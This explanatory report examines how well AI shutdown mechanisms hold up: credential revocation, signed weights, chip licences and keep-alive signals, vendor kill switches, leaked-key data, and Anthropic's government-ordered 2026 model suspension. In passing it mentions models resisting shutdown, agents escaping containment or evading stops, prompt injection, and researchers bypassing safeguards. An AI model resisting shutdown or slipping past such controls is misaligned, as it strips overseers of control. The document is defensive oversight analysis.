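# Shutting down deployed AI systems: how well keys, signed weights, chip checks and remote flags hold up

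## What a small kill mechanism is and how it can fail

A kill mechanism is any means of stopping an AI system or withdrawing its ability to run or act. News reports and draft laws usually say "kill switch", a term from machinery, where it fits better because one switch can shut off every machine in a factory. For AI, such a switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality", Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley said in an interview for Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026). A powerful model runs across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull, as Axios put it in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies therefore build layers of smaller stops.

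Those stops can go at several points along the path of a request. The model is a file of weights, the numbers that training produced. An operator loads the weights onto chips in a data centre and runs a service that gives customers access to the model. A customer's program sends text to that service over the internet together with an API key, a secret string that lets the program use the service. If the program is an agent, meaning that it lets the model take actions such as running code or sending mail, it also holds credentials for the other services it works with. Breaking this chain at different points can stop different things. Cancelling the API key cuts off one customer's access to the model, while cutting the power stops the service for everyone whose requests run on those machines.

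Most of these stops depend on a small item, and they have four parts. The *artifact* is the item itself, such as a key, signature, hash or flag. The *trigger* is the person or body able to set off the stop, or the act of doing so. The *enforcement point* is where the stop takes effect, such as a server, a chip or the model. The *confirmation* is evidence that it did take effect. For an API key, the trigger might be a member of the provider's security staff who marks the key as revoked (no longer valid), the enforcement point is the server that checks keys, and the confirmation is seeing new requests with that key fail.

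Confirming that a shutdown has taken effect is the easiest part to overlook. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the internet standard for cancelling access credentials, has the issuing server return a success code when it has cancelled a credential. Cancellation is meant to be immediate under the standard, but it may reach some servers before others. The code therefore confirms only that the issuer has recorded the cancellation, and someone has to check separately that every enforcement point has applied it.

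### Keys, tokens, hashes and signatures

An API key works much like a password for a program. The server keeps a list of valid keys and checks each incoming key against it. The provider revokes a key by removing it from the list. Anyone who copies the key can use it until it is revoked.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-page letter or the weights of a very large model, and changing a single number in the weights changes the hash. A data centre could keep a list of hashes of approved models and refuse to load any file whose hash isn't on it. But a hash shows only whether two files are the same. It doesn't show who made or approved a file, because anyone can compute one.

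To make digital signatures, a signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software combines a file's hash with the signing key to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can then check that a holder of the signing key signed exactly that file. The check doesn't show who used the key, so a thief with a copy can make signatures that pass. A stolen signing key is therefore usually much worse than a stolen API key, because the thief can pose as anyone the system would accept rather than as one customer.

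A token is a credential, usually with an expiry time, that shows what its holder may do. Lodderstedt and colleagues distinguish two designs. In one, the token is only a reference number, and the server that receives it must look up the details with the issuer every time. In the other, the token is self-contained. It lists the holder, the permission and the expiry time, normally with the issuer's signature, and the receiving server needs only the issuer's public key and a clock to check it. The self-contained design is faster and keeps working when the issuer is offline, but it gives the issuer no obvious way to take the token back, which matters a good deal for shutdown.

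### Levels and owners

The people who can stop an AI system are often not the people who built it. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, sort stops by "intervention levels", from the hardware and buildings up to the software and communications through which a system acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who hold technical control and can carry out a shutdown order. In a typical commercial deployment the controls lie roughly like this:

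| Level | A narrow stop | A broad stop | Usual owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | Refuse one account's requests | Withdraw the model from everyone | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model |
| Credentials | Revoke one agent's token | Revoke every credential in an organisation | Whoever issued the credentials |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses | The network operator or internet provider |
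| Chip | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole cluster | The data-centre operator |
| Data centre | Cut off one group of servers | Cut power to the site | The site's operator |

The levels overlap in practice. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among the controls to install at data centres, next to limits on the connections between chips. Control can also shift from a data centre's operator to an outside body. Under a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, chips would need a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically (CNAS (2024)).

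Unlike the other stops, a credential-level stop leaves the model running but removes its access to other systems. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells one called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, according to Axios. This may be enough for an agent that can do harm only through other people's services, but it does not stop an agent that has found another credential.

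Which level to use depends on the incident. In one example from Feldgoise and colleagues, a malicious customer misuses a commercial model, and blocking the customer's address or API access could be enough. In another, an agent has left its contained environment without the deployer noticing, and halting it may require several broader stops at once and coordination among their owners. Before ordering a stop, someone has to find out where the incident comes from, which stop would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that stop and how to reach them.

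### Five ways to fail

*Someone forges the stop.* Anyone who can imitate the trigger of a shutdown mechanism can use it for sabotage. The harm depends on how much the mechanism controls. Lodderstedt and colleagues see little danger when it controls a single token. They argue that an attacker who has guessed a token and the client's identity could do far more damage by using the token than by cancelling it, and that after a cancellation the rightful client can simply ask its user to grant access again. A false order to a large group of chips would be more serious. A 2024 Slashdot item about a proposal for remotely renewable chip licences warned that criminals could exploit a badly built one. Designers have reason to take that risk seriously even if no such attack has happened.

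*Something blocks it.* A network fault can keep the order from arriving. Someone who controls the machine can remove the check, and someone with a stolen signing key can issue new permissions as fast as the operator withdraws old ones. The model may also prevent or delay its own shutdown, which researchers call shutdown resistance. The usual advice is to keep the mechanism out of the model's reach. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes it as a separate control system outside the model's reasoning, so that the agent cannot ignore or disable it. MuleSoft, a vendor describing its own product, promises that its order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it".

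*It reaches only some copies.* This can happen inside a single company. Microsoft's Entra service, which manages sign-ins for many organisations, can cut off a user within minutes in several of Microsoft's main office applications. But Microsoft warns that administrators' changes to access policies or group membership may need up to a day to take effect everywhere, and the rapid revocation does not cover guest accounts. With AI systems, defenders must also find the copies. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, whom Hall also interviewed, thinks existing security tools could isolate a system as long as defenders know where it is running.

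*Nobody decides to use it.* Vermeer expects this even where the mechanism is trivial to build, because shutting down a system weakens the company's competitive position and disrupts its operations. People may also have to act before they have all the facts, or may not know that they need to act. In tests reported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the company's automated monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten, according to Axios. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) says current proposals also leave unclear "who pulls the trigger", what the mechanism shuts off and when that is justified.

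OpenAI has tried to deal with hesitation by making a pause the default. According to Axios, when the company's monitoring raises an alert about an agent that looks dangerous, responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The rule still depends on the monitoring raising an alert and on responders following the rule even when a pause is expensive.

*It stops too much.* On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify nationality at scale, so the order became in effect a global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by Alan Rozenshtein. The trigger and the enforcement point worked, but the mechanism lacked an artifact that could separate foreign nationals from other users.

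Guarding against one of these failures often makes another more likely. If any engineer on duty can order a shutdown, hesitation matters less but the order is easier to forge. Requiring two signatures has the opposite effect. A broad shutdown misses fewer copies but harms more bystanders, which gives people a reason not to use it.

### Failing open and failing closed

Every mechanism also needs a rule for what to do when a check cannot be completed, for instance because the connection is down or the server that holds the answer has crashed. A system fails closed if it stops in that case and fails open if it keeps running. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* recounts that railway engineers settled on signals that fail closed in the late nineteenth century, so that a broken wire or failed relay made the signal show "stop". MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses includes failing open, which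 it defines as falling back, after an error, to a less secure state than others available.

The stop system OpenAI uses on its own research computers is designed to fail safe, like the railway's. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if Control Room itself goes down.

Self-contained tokens behave differently because the server that receives one checks its signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. Suppose an issuer grants an agent a 60-minute token at noon and revokes it at 12:10. The signature is genuine and the token has not expired, so the agent keeps its access until 13:00, 50 minutes after the revocation. In general, a token with lifetime *L* that is revoked at time *t* after issue works for another *L* − *t*. This delay occurs even when the system works as designed and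 nobody attacks it. The developer guide *Revoking Access* explains that the only option in such a system is to wait for outstanding tokens to expire and refuse to issue new ones.

Sixty minutes is realistic because it is Microsoft's default. The company tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk. For applications that support it, Microsoft now sends revocation notices directly to the services that accept the tokens. The notices usually arrive almost at once but can take up to 15 minutes. With this method in place, Microsoft lets the tokens last up to 28 hours. That is presumably a good trade-off as long as the notices arrive, but if one were lost, the token could keep working until it expired.

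With a keep-alive signal, the controller sends regular messages permitting the system to run, instead of an order to stop, and the system halts when a message fails to arrive. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require such a message from the authorities every minute. Withdrawing permission would then take effect within a minute instead of 50. Blocking the signal would not help an attacker keep the system running, because the system halts without it. The message must be hard to forge, so this design still needs a signing key.

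The drawback is that a lost connection now stops every chip that depends on it. One message a minute is 1,440 a day. If one in 100,000 were lost, a chip that halted at the first gap would halt wrongly about once in 69 days, and a site with 10,000 chips would have about 144 wrong halts a day. Designers could let a chip run until it had missed three messages in a row. That would prevent nearly all the wrong halts from stray losses, but a halt could then take up to three minutes, and a ten-minute network outage would still bring down the whole site. That would be an annoyance for a research cluster, but if a hospital relied on the model, halting might be more dangerous than letting it run, and the operator might reasonably want a longer grace period.

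### The limit that copies set

Each of these mechanisms controls only the copies of a model that pass through its enforcement point. When a company runs a model solely on its own servers, every request passes through that point, and the company can stop the model simply by cutting the servers' power or network connection. Vermeer calls a local cutoff "probably technically trivial" but a global one almost impossible.

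An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, has no central switch. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it without contacting the developer, so revoking keys doesn't stop downloaded copies. A check in the accompanying software doesn't help much either, because whoever runs the weights also chooses the software around them. Stolen weights raise the same problem, and the thief also has a reason to hide them.

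Whoever controls the machine, the building or the network connection can still stop such copies, one at a time. Much of the appeal of putting the enforcement point in the chip is that every copy of a model has to run on some hardware. But a chip without the mechanism will run anything, so CNAS suggests, according to Axios, that countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips would have to coordinate to make sure all those chips have it built in.

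## API keys: cutting off a user or an agent

Revoking an API key is one of the narrowest ways to stop a deployed AI system, and its weaknesses are mostly mundane. Owners leave leaked keys unrevoked for years, and revoking a key often leaves other credentials working, including some created with that key.

### From issue to revocation

A customer creates a key in the provider's account settings and copies it into the program that will call the model, often through a small settings file stored with the code. When the provider's server checks the key, it also looks up the key's account and the models that account may use. Many keys have no expiry date, so they work until someone removes them from the provider's list.

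A large provider has many servers checking keys, and each may keep its own recent copy of the key list to save time. Revocation takes full effect only when every server has refreshed its copy. Servers also usually check a key only when a request arrives, so a long job already accepted may run to its end. Some products, such as MuleSoft's, offer both a soft stop, which lets an agent finish its work in progress, and a hard stop, which ends its traffic at once.

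Derived credentials cause longer delays. Many services exchange a long-lived secret or a user's sign-in for a session or a short-lived access token. They often also issue a refresh token, which the program uses to fetch new access tokens without another sign-in. Cancelling only the access token may achieve little, because the program can fetch another. Under the revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, a server that cancels a refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, if it supports doing so. When a client cancels an access token, the standard lets the server decide whether to cancel the refresh token too.

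Vendors of agent software are fairly open about this gap. To use the kill switch for AI agents from Okta, which manages sign-ins and permissions for companies, an administrator manually disables the agent's record, then the linked application, then the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent can then get no new tokens, but the ones it holds work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them as well. GDP Labs' *Agent Lifecycle*, a guide to a smaller product, labels revocation a "permanent kill switch" but lists a revoked agent's existing tokens as valid until expiry. The token in the earlier example kept working for 50 minutes after revocation, enough time for an agent making one request a second to make 3,000 requests.

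### Shortening the delay

The simplest remedy is to shorten the tokens' lifetime. If tokens last five minutes, a revoked agent keeps access for at most five minutes. But the agent must fetch a token 288 times a day instead of 24, and each fetch can fail. This is presumably part of why Microsoft found that short lifetimes made its services less reliable.

Short lifetimes also do not protect a permanent key that a program uses to get its tokens. SPIFFE, an open framework for identifying software, removes the need for that key. Each program receives a verifiable proof of its identity and uses it to get brief access to other services when needed, so there is no permanent key in a settings file to leak. An operator can cut off the program by refusing its next request for access.

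Another remedy is for the receiving service to check a token with the issuer each time it arrives. A revocation then takes effect at the next check. According to Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, documentation for a tool that connects AI agents to company data, a revoked client's tokens stop working "at the next validation".

If a service checks a token with its issuer on every request, an agent that makes ten requests a second causes 36,000 lookups an hour. Caching each answer for 30 seconds cuts this to 120, but a revoked token may then work for up to 30 seconds longer. If the issuer goes down, a service that fails closed halts every agent that uses it, while one that fails open may go on accepting revoked tokens.

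Issuers can instead notify the services that accept their tokens of each revocation, as Microsoft does. These shared signals avoid most of the lookups, but they reach only services that have arranged to receive them and can act on them. An agent that works across five companies' services may hold tokens from five issuers, and a notice from one issuer won't necessarily affect the tokens from the other four. The same gap can exist within a single employer. Elastic warns in draft documentation that removing a user from the company's sign-in system does not revoke the agent connections that user set up. An administrator has to revoke them by hand when the person leaves.

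### The key to the model and the keys to everything else

An agent usually calls its model with a credential from one company and uses credentials from other companies to send mail, change code, read a database or start servers. Revoking one credential leaves the rest in place.

Suppose an agent sorts a company's support mail. It calls a model with a key from the model's developer and reads the mailbox with a token from the mail provider. If the developer revokes the key, the agent can no longer use that model, but the mail token still works for any program that holds it. The company could also connect the agent to a different model, which can take very little effort. MuleSoft advertises that its customers can move every agent from OpenAI to Anthropic by changing a single reference. If the mail provider revokes its token, the agent can no longer read the mailbox, but it can still use the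 model and any other account it has credentials for. Stopping the agent completely requires revoking both the key and the token, and someone has to know the full list of credentials.

Such lists can be long, and parts of them end up in public. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by a company that scans code for leaked credentials, counted 24,008 distinct secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting models to outside tools. GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of them worked when it found them. It reported that Google API keys made up 19% of the working secrets and that database connection strings, which can include a username and password, made up 14%.

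In early 2026 the company also found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. One gave access to a healthcare company's entire corporate documentation, and others gave full access to a financial technology firm's server cluster. Cutting those companies off from a language model would not have blocked access to the documentation or the servers.

Many of these credentials are delegated, meaning a person has granted an agent some of their own permissions. Ideally, a delegated token names both the person and the agent, so an operator can block the agent without locking out the person. MuleSoft's kill switch documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, tells customers to set up their tokens this way. If the agent uses the person's own key instead, the service can't tell the two apart, and revoking the key stops both.

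### How long leaked keys keep working

GitGuardian scanned 1.94 billion public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub from 2025. It found 28.65 million newly exposed secrets, 34% more than in 2024. About 1.28 million were for AI services, up 81%, and 113,000 of those were keys for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

GitGuardian also retests secrets it found in earlier years. Of those it had confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026, so owners or issuers disabled only about one in twelve of the remaining secrets that year. The company gives the share still valid as 66% for leaks from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. Since 23% of the 2025 leaks had already stopped working, it seems that people who revoke a leaked key mostly do so early, and that a key still working after a year has a good chance of working for several more. This is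 only suggestive, because each year's group contains different keys.

GitGuardian does not give the number of keys it retested, and its figures cover only secrets whose validity it could test. It also sells tools for the problem it measures. By its risk model, about 10% of valid secrets have little impact, for example because they belong to test accounts. Still, the true rate would have to be far below 64% before anyone could assume that owners promptly revoke leaked keys.

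According to GitGuardian, many teams leave keys in place because replacing them tends to break things. GitGuardian analysed secrets that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware had collected from developers' machines and build servers, and found 33,185 distinct secrets in 294,842 places on 6,943 machines. A secret that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine. If its owner misses one copy when replacing it, any program that reads that copy breaks.

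Sharing keys is a problem for shutdown as well as for theft. If an agent shares a key with a company's billing program, revoking the key stops both, so staff may hesitate to revoke it even when the agent is plainly misbehaving. Giving each agent its own key avoids this problem but means more keys to keep track of.

### The two xAI leaks of 2025

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, had keys exposed twice in 2025. The first leak has the clearer timeline. On March 2, GitGuardian's scanner found an xAI key in a settings file on GitHub and automatically emailed the person who had published it, whose address was at xAI. The key stayed valid. Nearly two months later Philippe Caturegli, of the security consultancy Seralys, found it independently and posted about it. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models,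 some of them apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

GitGuardian then tried to reach xAI itself, which took several hours because the company had no easily identifiable security contact. It emailed xAI on the morning of April 30. By then, 59 days had passed since the email to the employee, and the key still worked. Twelve hours later, xAI asked GitGuardian to resubmit the report through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. A few hours after that, the repository was gone and the key no longer worked.

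The second leak came from Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), who published a script containing an xAI key on July 13. GitGuardian's scanner flagged it. According to TechRadar's *DOGE employee leaks private xAI API key from sensitive database* (2025), which drew on reporting by Brian Krebs of KrebsOnSecurity, the key gave access to at least 52 models, the newest created four days before the leak. The repository disappeared from GitHub after an email alerted Elez, but the key still worked. CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* also reports that researchers found the key working the day after publication. The exposure therefore lasted into at least a second day, but neither outlet says when xAI revoked the key.

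GitGuardian and KrebsOnSecurity, which dealt with the spring leak directly, trace it to an xAI employee, though CPO Magazine attributes this leak, too, to DOGE staff.

Deleting the file in July protected the key only from people who hadn't yet seen it. GitGuardian has seen the same mistake with Docker registries (stores of packaged software). About 18% of the registries it found open to the internet became inaccessible within weeks, but in several cases the exposed credentials still worked.

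### Who can revoke, and who could abuse it

A customer can normally revoke its own keys, and the issuer can revoke any customer's. A scanner such as GitGuardian's can only send a warning unless the issuer has agreed to act on its reports. The spring leak at xAI suggests that warnings should go to the issuer as well as the owner. GitGuardian had a similar experience in a joint study with Google, when it wrote to 600 organisations about leaked private keys, many of them for website certificates, and fewer than 10% responded. The leaked keys and certificates went out of use only after the researchers contacted the authorities that had issued the certificates.

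False reports from outsiders are a limited problem for leaked keys, because the issuer can check a reported key against its list. If a stranger has a working key, the key has leaked, and the issuer can revoke it without deciding whether the stranger is honest. As with stolen tokens, a malicious reporter could do more damage by using the key than by reporting it.

A report that somebody's agent is misbehaving carries no such proof. If an issuer revokes first and investigates later, a competitor could use false complaints to stop a rival's agent. If it investigates first, a dangerous agent keeps its access in the meantime. A temporary suspension may be the best compromise, at least where a few hours of lost service would do little harm.

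A stolen administrator account is more worrying because it can reach so much. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announced bulk controls for security incidents. Enterprise owners, organisation administrators and members with a particular permission can now choose which type of credential to cancel, for one user or for everyone. For instance, they can delete a user's personal access tokens but keep the SSH keys that user connects with. Earlier emergency actions cancelled all of a user's credentials at once, so the change makes it easier to cut off only part of a user's access.

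The same controls would let an intruder with an administrator's account cancel every token of one type across a company, and the automated jobs and agents that depend on those tokens would fail until staff issued new ones. GitHub records each action in an audit log and emails the affected users, which should reveal misuse quickly, but only after the tokens have been cancelled. Requiring a second administrator to approve bulk actions would give better protection but slow the response to a real incident. An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to evade a revocation by creating new credentials. The July 2026 case of OpenAI's agents, covered below, involved forged administrator tokens.

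### MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch

MuleSoft's product combines these pieces in a system built for agents. The customer sends its agents' requests through a model proxy, a server between the agents and the models. Each request carries a signed token that names the agent. One policy on the proxy, called Rogue Agent Detection, flags an agent when it finds signs of trouble such as leaked personal data, attempts to gain extra permissions, or prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads). A person reviews the flag and decides whether to quarantine the agent. A second policy, the Agent Kill Switch, then compares the name in each request with a list of blocked agents and refuses exact matches. An operator can reverse the quarantine at any time.

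How well MuleSoft's kill switch works depends heavily on how the customer sets it up. According to MuleSoft's documentation, a quarantined agent loses access only to proxies that have the kill switch policy, which administrators must apply to each proxy separately. The detection and kill switch policies must read the agent's name from the same field of the token, or the system may flag one identity and block another. If an administrator switches on detection without adding any rules, the proxy forwards every request and detects nothing. The feature works only on gateways that customers run themselves.

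In its announcement, MuleSoft promises that the kill switch instantly revokes an agent's tokens and blocks the credentials it relies on. The documented steps only block the agent at the model proxy, with no procedure for revoking its access to mail, code or cloud accounts. Based on the documentation, an operator who quarantines an agent should still revoke its credentials for those accounts at the services that issued them.

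There seems to be no published independent test of the vendor's promise that the switch holds against an evasive agent. The promise is more plausible because the real key for the model provider sits behind a separate key for each team or agent. An agent that loses access to the proxy should therefore have no provider key with which to call the model directly, unless it has picked up a working key somewhere else. A convincing test would resemble the shutdown drills that TechTarget recommends, in which staff trigger the stop under several kinds of failure, time it, verify that the credentials no longer work and check that the agent cannot get around it.

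Operators can trigger the switch from MuleSoft's console, from Slack or Microsoft Teams, or through an API. This helps an engineer who gets an alert outside working hours, but it also gives an intruder more ways to attempt a false stop. MuleSoft relies on the stop being reversible to limit the harm from a mistake. Its competitors are building similar controls. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, introduced an AI Kill Switch in November that begins with access to models and is meant to lead to coordinated containment of agents.

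All of these products can block an agent only if it has been identified. MuleSoft cites a survey of 306 corporate security chiefs in which fewer than half could identify every AI agent running in their organisation.

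## June 2026: Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all its customers, three days after releasing them. Its other models kept running. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. The US government had ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to both models.

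### From the first call to the loss of access

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday, June 11, to share a report in which its researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

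Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" and offered no details. The models were still running when the deadline passed at 2:30.

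Anthropic received the written directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It announced the suspension on its status page at 8:50 p.m. Pulsetic's copy of the notice, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), lists the suspension as a "minor" incident. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, posted its own notice at 9:26 p.m. Axios reports that access to Fable ended at about 10 p.m., nine hours after the call and just over four and a half hours after the directive.

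Those hours are a poor measure of how fast the switch itself works, because Anthropic's executives were still arguing their case to officials after they learned that export rules were coming, and the company does not seem to have published when it told its engineers to act. The clearest lesson from the timing is that Anthropic let an informal deadline pass but obeyed a legal order the same evening.

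### Withdrawing one model

Each request to a model service names a model, and the service sends the request to machines that have loaded that model's weights. To withdraw one model, the provider can remove it from the list of available models, unload its weights from those machines, or do both. Requests for that model then fail, but customers can still use the same API keys for other models.

The artifact is the model's entry on the provider's list, and the enforcement point is the set of servers that check the list. Confirming the shutdown is unusually easy because any customer can send a request to the withdrawn model and see whether it fails. The shutdown is also easy to reverse, since the provider still has the weights. Anthropic has not described its steps in this much detail, but what customers saw is consistent with this account.

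Conditions for the shutdown were about as favourable as possible. Anthropic disagreed with the order but carried it out, and the weights were on servers that the company or its cloud partners controlled. No thief was running a stolen copy and the model did nothing to prevent its own shutdown, so the case doesn't show how well this kind of shutdown would work against resistance. It also didn't test defences against a forged order, because the directive followed hours of calls between senior officials and the company's executives, who had little reason to doubt that it was genuine.

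Ansari (2026) gives some idea of how much those conditions matter. In *Beyond Training*, he rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of deployed models, using evidence from four vendors. For 15 of them, the basic technology is already in commercial use. But he concludes that they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium capability. He rated none of the 20 as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

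### Cloud services, resellers and unfinished work

Anthropic also had to stop copies of the models outside its own service. AWS had launched Fable through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates, and Amazon Bedrock, which keeps customers' data inside Amazon's infrastructure (AWS, 2026). According to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the AWS notice, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. The shutdown on Bedrock therefore depended on AWS acting on Anthropic's request.

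Gateways, which pass customers' requests on to models from many developers, also suspended access. Vercel announced a suspension for all users in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* and said other Anthropic models remained available. LLM Gateway blocked Fable 5 on both its direct route to Anthropic and its route through Bedrock, according to its notice *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*. Its customers received an error saying the model "has been deactivated", and its automatic routing skipped Fable.

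Customers of a smaller reseller got a much less useful message. APIYI's *claude-fable-5 supply paused* (2026), posted at 10:25 p.m. Eastern time, reproduces the error that calls through Bedrock were returning. The error described an unexpected internal fault and advised the caller to try again. A program receiving this message would probably treat the shutdown as a brief outage and keep sending requests. The message was also weak evidence of a shutdown, because a crashed server could return the same one.

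There is little evidence about what happened to requests already in progress. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026), a trade article from The State of AI, reports that running sessions began to fail and that new requests went to the older Opus 4.8 model, but it names no source for this. The errors from APIYI and LLM Gateway show that this substitution did not happen everywhere. Whether it did probably depended on the software between the customer and the model.

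Unfinished work matters more for a model like Fable, which AWS advertised as able to work for extended periods without intervention. If an agent was halfway through moving a company's files when Fable was switched off, the agent would stop unless it had a substitute model, and someone would have to work out which files it had moved. An agent with a substitute would carry on under a weaker model, as it could after losing an API key.

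Customers may not know which of their programs depend on the model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to check their model names, aliases (names that can point to different models over time) and fallback rules. It also told them to find out whether any supplier could still be routing requests to a suspended model.

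### What providers have published about suspension

The notices from AWS, Vercel and APIYI record what each company did that night. They don't set out a standing procedure, with a time limit, a list of who can order a withdrawal or a rule for unfinished jobs. Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their clouds, but neither seems to have published similar detail.

OpenAI's published time limits for Control Room and for pausing suspicious agents, described earlier, do not cover withdrawing a model from customers. Comparing them with Anthropic's four and a half hours would be unfair, because that time included talks with the government and coordination with other companies.

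Anthropic described part of a procedure after the event, in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It proposed to score each jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to use
- how easily others could find it

For the most severe class, the company promised to start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it had confirmed the severity, and it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic developed the proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It could help companies and governments agree on when a finding is serious, but it doesn't set a score at which a provider should withdraw a model altogether.

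### Why everyone lost access

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic says it cut off everybody else as well because the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The explanation is plausible. A provider can estimate a user's location from an internet address, and Anthropic already barred use from within China, but location doesn't establish nationality. A US citizen and a foreign colleague may sit in the same office and use the same company account. The problem is harder with an API key, because the provider receives requests from a customer's program and often knows nothing about the person using it. To comply precisely, Anthropic would have needed proof of nationality from its users, and its business customers would have needed it from theirs.

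Anthropic had chosen the few organisations that used Mythos, but knowing its customers was not enough to comply with the order, which also covered foreign nationals who worked for those organisations.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent on June 26. The letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). This new criterion made precise enforcement possible, because Anthropic could apply it through its existing accounts without asking anyone's nationality.

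Oddly, Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. Fable 5, however, had many users, most of them anonymous.

### The dispute over Amazon's report

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was and about how the company had responded to it.

The government's case starts from the power of the underlying model, which Anthropic doesn't dispute. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only Fable's safeguards kept those abilities from the public, so officials had reason to worry when researchers got past some of those safeguards within days of the launch. An administration official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because none had reached Mythos's level.

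David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, says the administration first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the controls (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

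In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that does such assessments.

Anthropic replied in a June 12 statement that Amazon had found something minor. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed showed a few simple, known vulnerabilities. It distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks one kind of behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range. Outside testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can currently rule out narrow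 ones, so requiring a recall for each one would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic later tested Amazon's examples on other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

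The public evidence favours Anthropic on the narrow question of whether the report exposed a new danger. Most of that evidence comes from the company, but it includes the names of the models tested and the results, while the government has published no assessment of its own. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. According to Nolan, it was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it.

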